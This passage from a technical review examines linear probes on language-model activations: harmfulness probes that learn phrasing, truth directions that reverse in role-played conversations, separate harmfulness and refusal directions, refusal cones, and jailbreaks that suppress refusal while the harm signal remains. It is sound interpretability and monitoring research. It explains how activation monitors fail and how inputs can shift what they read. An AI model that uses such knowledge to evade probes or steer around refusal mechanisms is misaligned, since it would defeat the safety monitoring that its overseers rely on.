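| Only a non-linear probe reads the new inputs | The encoding of the new inputs is not linear |
| No probe reads the new inputs | The information is missing at that layer, or the probes need more data |

If the direction changes with context, the claim that one fixed direction works everywhere is false, but the encoding may still be linear within each context. None of the studies below ran all of these tests.

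### Probes that learned the phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. When the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests, accuracy was above 98%. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of malicious requests that the probes had not seen, accuracy was between 0% and 43%. The accuracy of one probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 99.4% to 0.4%.

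AdvBench contains only malicious requests, so an accuracy of 0.4% means that the probe scored nearly all of them below its threshold. The probe may still have scored them higher than harmless requests, in which case a lower threshold would have caught many of them.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the original task required any understanding of harm. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short phrases and add up how strongly each one favours a label. These classifiers don't use the language model's activations, yet their accuracy on the original datasets was between 0.84 and 1.00, and mostly above 0.95. A probe's success on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes harmfulness.

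In the next test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each malicious request but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified 63–92% of these harmless copies as malicious. GPT-4o then reworded the copies to remove the phrasing of the malicious requests, and the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the AdvBench copies rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the errors.

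Individual words also affected the probes' results. The probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which tests whether models are over-cautious by using questions such as how to kill a Python process.

These failures had little to do with linearity, since a small neural network trained on the same activations was 99% accurate on familiar requests but only about 23–30% accurate on the harmless copies. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, classified 94–98% of familiar requests correctly. If such shallow cues are enough to fit the training data, a probe can be trained successfully without using deeper ones.

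When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but asking the question changes the prompt, and so changes the activations, and a model might work out whether a request is harmful only when asked. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a short instruction to judge whether a statement is correct can make the fitted truth direction almost perpendicular to the one fitted without it.

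Wang and colleagues also projected the activations onto their main directions of variation and found that malicious requests and their harmless copies were close together. They took this as a sign that the activations mostly reflect structure. But a concept can be perfectly readable from the activations and still account for too little of their variation to appear in such a projection.

So the results count against these probes and their training data. To test how the model encodes maliciousness, researchers would train a probe on malicious requests and their harmless copies, correctly labelled, so that phrasing no longer predicted which requests were malicious.

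### When both classes use the same words

XSTest allows something close to that test. It has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, and the harmful prompts reuse the alarming words of the harmless ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on it for four base models, which have not yet had chat training. He divided the prompts into eight groups, each with harmful and harmless prompts on the same theme, and tested each probe only on a group left out of its training.

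Tsatsos measured success by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it doesn't depend on where the threshold is set.

He also trained several text-only baselines, which are classifiers that use the words or characters of a prompt but not the model's activations. If a probe does no better than such a baseline, its success is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording. Finally, he tested everything on a second collection, OR-Bench, with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

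| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | |

On XSTest, the probes beat the best text-only baseline by 0.15 to 0.20, so they must have used information that the baseline could not get from the wording. On OR-Bench, they beat it by 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless but alarming prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect how harmful a prompt sounds, which seems right.

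The probes' AUCs depend heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with ordinary instructions, the AUCs were between 0.944 and 0.998. From that comparison alone, a researcher would have concluded that the probes detected harmfulness almost perfectly.

Thresholds did not transfer between datasets either. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found may therefore come from a shift in scores.

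The drop on OR-Bench does not show that the models lack a linear encoding of harmfulness. Tsatsos trained the probes on only 450 prompts, none of them from OR-Bench, in activation spaces of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. OR-Bench's labels also come from its own moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

### Directions that rotate without much loss

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works after the model is trained further. He applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a model fine-tuned on text generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In each model he computed a safety direction, which runs from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones.

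The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors. The probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, 38 directions computed from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

A rotation of 30° sounds large, but a simple calculation shows why it does little damage. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

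AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the direction rotates by an angle θ away from the probe and the spread stays the same, the gap d shrinks to d·cos θ. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to d = 2.09. After a rotation of 30°, d is 2.09 × 0.87 = 1.81, and the AUC is still 0.90.

The actual losses were usually smaller than this calculation predicts. On the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation available to a newly trained probe, compared with a predicted 82–86%. One possible reason is that part of the rotation lies in directions perpendicular to w, which don't affect the score.

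Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a better measure than the angle. They compare two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ by

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores. For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. But if the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the second coordinate hardly affects either score, and the correlation is 99/101, or 0.98. In experiments with truth probes, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe for one kind of truth worked on another. The ordinary cosine explained 56%.

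A rotation between two models is not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns one model at a time. The same arithmetic also applies within a single model, so a large angle between directions fitted in two contexts does not show that the model encodes the concept differently in them.

### Long prompts

The most extreme failure on unoptimised inputs came from averaging a probe's scores over very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on requests they had embedded in whole code repositories. Harmless prompts built in a similar way had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. The linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

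Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is still about −1. A linear probe trained the same way, but scored by the highest value of a moving average, missed only 2% of the long attacks. If the surrounding code had changed the direction that encodes harmful requests, this probe should have failed too. The moving-average probe also flagged 14% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe, probably because some short passage among 900,000 tokens is likely to score high by chance.

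A non-linear probe that learns which tokens to weight still missed 88% of the long attacks, so non-linearity alone did not help. Training such a probe on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues got most of the benefit without long training prompts by changing how the probe combines its scores. One design, which uses the highest weighted average from any ten-token window, missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. These results count against averaging over the whole prompt and give little reason to doubt the probe's direction.

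### Typos, word order and translation

In most of these experiments, researchers trained a probe on one kind of input and tested it on another. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead altered true and false statements, trained new probes on the altered statements, and tested them on statements altered in the same way. This test is more informative for the LRH because, if these probes fail, the explanation can't be that they learned the cues of a different dataset.

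The alterations included typos, stray punctuation, translation into French or Spanish, and the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. Haller and colleagues did not test free paraphrases, because they are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. They measured how unusual each set of statements was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

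For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear and non-linear probes both had an AUC of at least 0.96 on one set of simple statements. As alterations made the statements more unusual, both declined at nearly the same rate, with slopes of −0.46 and −0.43. The model's own answers about whether the statements were true also became less reliable, with a slope of −0.64. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the non-linear probes declined faster than the linear ones.

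If typos had moved the truth of a statement from a linear encoding to a non-linear one, the non-linear probes should have degraded less than the linear ones. More likely, the model itself became worse at telling true statements from false ones. However, Haller and colleagues always probed the layer that worked best for the original statements, so the information may have been easier to read at a different layer. Their results count against both the linear and non-linear versions of the claim that truth is readable whatever the wording.

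Negation was an exception. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on plain statements often fail on negated ones, but the retrained probes of Haller and colleagues separated true from false as well on negated statements as on the originals. Poulis and colleagues traced much of the earlier failure to the choice of layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranks false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, a probe trained on the same statements classifies both plain and negated statements correctly.

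### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The strongest evidence against one fixed direction comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and yes-or-no questions. For each question, they recorded the activation at the answer token twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a linear probe to tell the factual answers from the false ones. They then tracked the margin, the score of the factual answer minus the score of the false one, summed over all questions. A negative margin means the false answers score higher in total than the factual ones.

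In the first, simple test, a user tells the model that it is opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. The margin for basic science questions shrank after this instruction and became negative after a couple of examples. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way.

A small invented model shows how this can happen even if every encoding is linear. Let s be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 in an ordinary conversation and −1 on opposite day. Suppose the activation is

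h = 3scu + sv

where u and v are perpendicular directions. The model encodes along u whether an answer is the one that the conversation calls for, and along v whether it is true. In ordinary conversations these always agree, so a probe fitted there by subtracting class averages points along 3u + v. Its score is proportional to 9sc + s, which is 10s in ordinary conversations and −8s on opposite day. The probe gets every answer backwards, although a probe along v would be right in both contexts. If the activation had no v term, no linear probe could be right in both, because changing c would reverse the sign of w·h for every answer.

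To find something like v, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions, labelled by actual truth, to the training data. This gave them a direction that was consistent whether or not it was opposite day. They then used it in two longer conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

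The direction still reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, but it stayed roughly stable for general science questions in the same conversations. The model's answers showed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

Several further tests help to explain the reversal:

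- Most of the conversations were scripts that other models had written, but a live conversation with Gemma had a similar effect.
- When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth with the speaker.
- Two science-fiction stories, one about a language model that becomes conscious and one about a civilisation inside the sun, had much weaker effects.
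- When the model criticised its own earlier answers about chakras, the margin recovered partly, but not enough to become positive.

Lampinen and colleagues think the activations change to fit the role the model is playing, which explains these results well. The direction may encode something like "true according to the current speaker". If the model treats opposite day as a game in which the speaker still knows the right answers, neither ordinary questions nor opposite day could separate that concept from actual truth. The probe would then have learned the wrong concept, but that concept might still be perfectly linear.

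The answers on one topic moved from one side of the direction to the other, but the general questions stayed stable, which supports this reading. If the whole encoding of truth had changed sign, the science questions would have reversed as well.

The alternative is that the model encodes actual truth along different directions in different conversations, or stops encoding it for some topics. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues would have had to train new probes on the topic questions inside the conversations. They also used only a few conversations, and the effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Under either explanation, the direction they found is not a reliable sign of actual truth in every context.

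### Can one direction cover every context?

Ying and colleagues give a good reason not to infer from such failures that no common direction exists. They trained separate probes on several kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, such as empirical, logical and ethical truth. These probes worked well on one another's statements but were close to chance on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, including sycophantic lies, so there was a common direction that training on any single kind of truth had failed to find.

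They also ran a test similar to opposite day, in which they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and labelled true statements as lies because those statements broke the instruction. A probe trained with these labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it mostly ranked them backwards, as one would expect if true statements had stayed on the same side of the direction despite the instruction. The opposite-day instruction moved true statements to the other side in Gemma, but a prompt that asks for falsehoods does not always reverse the encoding of truth in this way.

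Poulis and colleagues found another way that probes depend on context. A probe trained on statements that compare two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements that require counting among five cities. A probe trained on the counting statements reached 0.82, so the truth of those statements was at least partly readable along some direction. For longer sums and harder counting tasks, even newly trained probes did poorly. Poulis and colleagues can't rule out a non-linear encoding in those cases, but the models may also have failed to work out the answers. The experiments did not check whether the models had worked them out.

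The results of Lampinen and colleagues and of Poulis and colleagues are therefore evidence against treating the directions found so far as universal signs of truth. They would count against every fixed direction only if joint training also failed, but it succeeded in the experiments of Ying and colleagues, at least for the kinds of statements in the training data. A stronger test would train one probe on topic questions from many conversations and test it on held-out conversations. If it failed there, while probes trained within each of those conversations succeeded, the direction would probably depend on context.

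## How models encode and use harmfulness

A truth probe that fails in a role-played conversation may have tracked what the speaker would say rather than what is true. Similarly, when a probe misses a harmful request, we can't tell from the probe's score how the model itself classified the request. A miss has four possible explanations, and only one of them contradicts linear encoding.

### Four explanations of a missed request

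| Explanation | What the model encodes | Consequence for the LRH |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges the request | "Harmless", along its usual direction | None, because the probe read the model's state correctly |
| The model registers the harm along another direction | "Harmful", linearly, where the probe has no weight | Counts against a single harmfulness direction, but not against linear encoding |
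| The probe read a correlate of harm | "Harmful", possibly along one fixed direction | None, because the probe learned the wrong thing |
| The encoding of harm is non-linear | "Harmful", in a form that no linear probe can read | Contradicts linear encoding of harmfulness at that layer |

If the model mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, even a perfect probe of its judgement will score the request as harmless. Under the definition of representation formation, this is an error, because people supply the labels. A few such errors are within the tolerance. If they were common, the model would not linearly represent harmfulness over those inputs, but it might still linearly represent what it treats as harmful.

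If the model encodes the harm along another direction, one linear probe may still cover both directions. Suppose ordinary harmful requests give the activation (3, 0), harmful requests that evade the original probe give (0, 3), and harmless requests give (0, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) detects the ordinary harmful requests but misses the evading ones, while a probe with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1.5 classifies all three correctly.

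Probes can learn a correlate of harm, such as alarming words, even when it doesn't improve their accuracy. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose the first coordinate encodes harm, the second encodes bluntness, and the training requests lie at (1, 1) if harmful and (−1, −1) if harmless. A probe that uses only harm is perfectly accurate, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights harm and bluntness equally is also perfectly accurate, but its margin is about 1.41, so training selects it. This probe classifies a harmful but very polite request at (1, −2) as harmless, although its harm coordinate is still 1. The proof requires the correlation only in the training examples nearest the boundary.

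In a non-linear encoding, harmful requests might produce activations of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and harmless ones (0, 0) or (1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so no linear probe can read harmfulness from these activations, whatever data researchers fit it to.

### A representation that can be wrong

To say that a model misjudged a request is to assume that a state can represent harmfulness and still be wrong about it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds this possibility into the conditions for representation. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

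- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

Misrepresenting a property is different from not representing it. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher edits the activation to indicate a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then accepts the sentence, the activation had misrepresented the word. If the activations carried no information about parts of speech, there would be nothing to correct.

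Whether a representation can be wrong depends on what "information" means. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing meant carrying information in this sense, no representation could be false. Probing relies on a statistical sense, in which a state carries information about harm if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about harm. A state that matches the harmfulness of 99% of requests carries information in this sense, even though it is wrong about the other 1%.

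*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) rejects misrepresentation as a criterion for representation. Harding includes it so that correct representations can explain a system's successes and incorrect ones its failures. Yetman replies that someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone who drives only on highways will do well with a map that shows only the highways correctly. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain success or failure. Yetman proposes four conditions instead: a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant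 for its purposes.

The maps show that success and accuracy don't always go together, but they don't undermine Harding's criterion, which requires only that a representation could be wrong. The highway map meets it, since it is wrong about most streets. In a footnote, Yetman makes the better objection that knowledge is a representational state and cannot be false. But Harding's criteria apply only to states of a system's components, so they may not cover knowledge. On either account, a state that is wrong about the harmfulness of one request can still represent harmfulness.

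### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

A probe for harmfulness might detect only that the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that models represent the two separately. Zhao and colleagues studied two Llama chat models and one Qwen chat model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after each request. They compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. The model has read the whole request by both tokens, so both activations can carry information about all of it.

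Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so to separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers studied the exceptions, which are harmful requests that the model carried out and harmless ones that it refused. At each position, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and those of answered harmless requests, then checked which average the exceptions resembled. Harmful requests that the model carried out mostly resembled refused harmful ones at the end of the request, but resembled answered harmless ones at the end of the template. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore grouped mainly by harmfulness at the end of the request and by behaviour at the end of the template.

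This comparison is itself a linear readout. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages, the score for an activation h is

cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂) = h·(μ₁/|μ₁| − μ₂/|μ₂|) / |h|

Dividing by the length |h| doesn't change the sign, so at any one layer the score classifies requests exactly as a linear probe with b = 0 would.

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. They computed a refusal direction the same way from refused and accepted requests, but measured at the end of the template. On Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1.

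A low cosine alone is weak evidence that two directions encode different things. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) points out that independently chosen directions in 3,584 dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default. But activations may vary in far fewer dimensions than the layer has. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimated that activations at the position where four chat models commit to a reply vary in only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions. Random directions in a 15-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.26. The cosine also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers.

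*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) fitted harmfulness directions separately for English and several Indian languages in one multilingual model. In a middle layer, the English direction had an average cosine of 0.90 with the others. The change in activations that accompanies refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harmfulness direction at any layer. This low cosine is more informative because the comparison across languages shows that the method can detect a shared direction when there is one.

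### The reply-inversion test

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations can make it refuse harmless requests, so a refusal doesn't show which concept the edit changed. Zhao and colleagues used a reply-inversion test to tell the two apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a harmless request, making the model more inclined to refuse should keep the answer at "No", while making it judge the request harmful should change the answer to "Certainly".

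Adding the harmfulness direction moved answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction moved answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. These results are hard to explain if the harmfulness direction only triggers refusal phrases.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on newer models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But when he matched the size of the shift in Llama to that of a random direction, the harmfulness direction reversed no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore better for Qwen than for Llama 3.1.

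### Categories of harm

The harmfulness direction also varies with the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each risk category in a labelled dataset. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The refusal direction for the same category had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the other refusal directions. Steering worked best with the direction from the same category as the request.

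A probe fitted to one category could therefore miss harm in another, even though every category has a linear encoding. But directions with a cosine of 0.6 can still share a useful common direction. Suppose each category's direction is a mixture of a shared direction c and a category-specific part that is perpendicular to c and to the other categories' specific parts. If every pair of categories has a cosine of 0.6, each category's direction has a cosine of √0.6, or 0.77, with c. Suppose also that each category's direction separates harmful from harmless requests by four standard deviations, with equal noise in every direction. A probe along c then works for every category, but it separates the requests by only 3.1 standard deviations, which raises the error rate from 2.3% to 6.1%.

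### When the model complies and the signal remains

Zhao and colleagues then looked at jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to carry out requests it would normally refuse. They calculated a harmfulness score and a refusal score for each input, both averaged over layers. Several kinds of jailbreak lowered the refusal score but often left the harmfulness score high. Similarly, when a model was trained on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, it began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

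A detector based on the harmfulness score flagged 91–100% of the successful jailbreaks produced by an optimiser, depending on the model, but only 42–75% of those that rely on persuasion. The result for optimised jailbreaks doesn't show how reliable the score would be in an obfuscated-activation attack, because the optimiser's objective rewarded only compliance, not a lower harmfulness score.

Zhao and colleagues interpret a low harmfulness score on a persuasive request as a sign that the model represents the request as harmless. This is plausible, since persuasion is meant to change how a request appears. But the score comes from a linear readout fitted to ordinary requests, so the readout may have missed harmfulness that the model did encode. The model might have encoded it along another direction, or the readout might partly measure a correlate of harmfulness that persuasive wording removes.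 Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, and say that models may also encode it in other ways.

The same gap between encoding and behaviour appears without jailbreaks. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that when models fail to refuse harmful requests in languages with little training data, they often still encode the harm. The paper uses the score along one direction to test whether harmfulness is readable, and adds or removes the same direction to test whether that direction affects refusal.

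Models also seem to differ in how much their refusals depend on the harmfulness direction. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of an activation between matched requests and measured how much of the effect of copying the whole activation each part reproduced. In OLMo-3-7B, copying 16 directions that encode moral content reproduced 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, compared with 59% for the harm direction. The OLMo result comes from only 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for a related estimate of the difference between judgement and refusal included zero. Even so, how one model uses a representation is a poor guide to how another uses it.

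### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that many directions can control refusal. They used optimisation instead of averaging activations to search for directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful requests when removed. Removing a direction also had to leave the model's answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

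They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₙ, the set of all sums

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

is a cone. It contains only sums with non-negative coefficients because subtracting one of the directions could weaken refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The cones worked less reliably as their dimension increased, and in the Qwen family this decline was faster in smaller models than in larger ones.

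Perpendicular directions don't always act independently. Suppose a later layer turns the activation (p, q) into (p, q + p). Setting the first coordinate to zero before that layer changes the second coordinate after it from q + p to q. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in real models, so they defined two directions as representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several refusal directions that meet this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once suppressed refusal further, which suggests that they don't all work through exactly the same mechanism.

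### Does the model use the directions an optimiser finds?

A model can have many directions that control refusal but only one encoding of harm. Suppose a model refuses whenever r·h, a single weighted sum of its activations h, exceeds a threshold. Adding any direction that has a positive dot product with r to h then pushes the model towards refusal. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with r, and adding any non-negative mixture of them would raise the sum. One linear readout would therefore produce a five-dimensional cone of directions that increase refusal.

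Removing a direction is a more demanding test, because each of those five directions carries only a fifth of the signal along r. But a direction can pass this test without encoding harm. For example, suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. The first is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, the second is 1 for every request, and the model refuses when their sum exceeds 2.5. Removing the second coordinate lowers the sum for harmful requests from 3 to 2, so the model stops refusing them, even though that coordinate is the same for harmful and harmless requests.

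| Edit | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1), sum 3, refuses | (0, 1), sum 1, answers |
| Remove the second coordinate | (2, 0), sum 2, answers | (0, 0), sum 0, answers |
| Add 2 to the second coordinate | (2, 3), sum 5, refuses | (0, 3), sum 3, refuses |

The second coordinate meets all the conditions for a refusal direction, but it has the same value for every request and so carries no information about harm. Every non-negative mixture of the two coordinates also meets the conditions, so the model has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions even though it encodes harm along one direction. Under Harding's criteria, the second coordinate does not represent harmfulness because it fails the information criterion.

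Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether the model ever uses the directions they found, or whether those directions lie in regions that no input reaches. By optimising inputs, they reduced the component of harmful requests' activations along one of the independent directions. This shows that inputs can change the activation along that direction, but not that ordinary requests differ along it. To test whether the model uses these directions on ordinary requests, researchers could score harmful and harmless ones along each direction, then copy only that component from one request to another. They would also have to rule out hidden pathways, since optimised edits readily act through them when they exist.

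The search may also limit how different the directions can be. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of them towards the same target responses, and acknowledge that this may make fully distinct mechanisms harder to find.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by computing directions from ordinary prompts. They compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, unclear questions and tasks that a model can't perform. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of the directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model has no body.

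At the strength Joad and colleagues used in their main comparison, each direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts, which left little room for refusal rates to differ. Removing directions was more informative. Taking out a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 70–87% of the refusals in three models, while taking out directions from individual kinds mostly stopped far fewer. The researchers also found that the 11 directions draw on a shared core of features, plus others specific to a style or subject. This is consistent with refusal having one common linear component and several additions.

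### Why counting erased directions is misleading

One popular way to count a concept's directions is to erase them one by one. A researcher fits a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from every activation, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats this until no probe works. The number of probes is supposed to equal the number of dimensions in which the model encodes the concept.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that this count can change when the concept does not. Let S and N be independent random numbers with the same normal distribution, and let the concept be the sign of S. If the activation is (S, N), the first probe is (1, 0). Erasing that direction leaves only N, so the count is one.

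Now mix the noise into the first coordinate, so that the activation is (S + N, N). This loses no information, since subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers S, and the best probe is (1, −1). Erasing this direction leaves only the part of the activation along (1, 1), which is proportional to

(S + N) + N = S + 2N

This still depends on S, and its sign matches the sign of S about 65% of the time, so a second probe works. That brings the count to two, although S is a single number.

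The procedure fails because it erases the direction used to read S instead of the direction along which S is stored. In the mixed activation, increasing S moves the activation along (1, 0), while the probe for S is (1, −1). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, N) and removes all information about S in one step.

The count can rise further with more correlated coordinates. If S appears in three coordinates, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, 2 and 3, the procedure counts three directions for that one number. Jin and colleagues also tested a concept that consists of two numbers. When they mixed it into eight correlated coordinates, the procedure counted eight directions in all 200 random mixtures. It counted two when they only rotated the coordinates.

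The number of successful probes for harmfulness depends on how the concept mixes with everything else in the activation, and on how researchers fit the probes and decide when to stop. A long series of them therefore doesn't show that the model has many encodings of harm, or that one encoding has many dimensions. Kumar and colleagues also found that erasing one probe can distort the activations that later probes work on. If the first probe has learned a mixture of harm and bluntness, for example, erasing it removes some of the bluntness and leaves some of the harm.

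### Many activations, one behaviour

Evasion results show that very different activations can lead to the same behaviour. A model might have several separate linear encodings of harm, or one encoding with several dimensions. It might also produce the behaviour without representing harm at all.

Some evidence suggests that models have several related linear encodings of harmfulness, mainly because the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories. These directions come from ordinary requests, and steering along them changes the model's answers about harm. But the cosine similarities between them suggest that they share a large component, so they may be better described as one encoding with several dimensions, such as a general degree of harm and several values for its type. The available experiments can't distinguish between these descriptions. The LRH doesn't depend on which is correct,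 because a feature with several dimensions is still linear on Olah's definition if it adds and scales.

Refusal cones and independent refusal directions show that many edits can produce or prevent a refusal, but not that each direction carries information about harm. One linear readout with a threshold would partly explain why many edits have this effect.

A model could also refuse without representing harm, by matching requests against memorised patterns. Yetman discusses such explanations as "look-up tables" and argues that they fail when models generalise to inputs unlike their training data. The reply-inversion test is evidence against this explanation for harmfulness, at least in Qwen, because a list of patterns that trigger refusals would not explain why the harmfulness direction changes the answer to a question about harm while the refusal direction does not.

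In the evasion results, however, the model complies, and it can do that without representing harm. To translate a threatening letter into French, a model has to encode what the letter says, but it doesn't have to encode the threat as a reason to refuse. A completed translation therefore shows that the activations carried the letter's content, but not that they also carried a judgement of harm in a form the probe failed to read.

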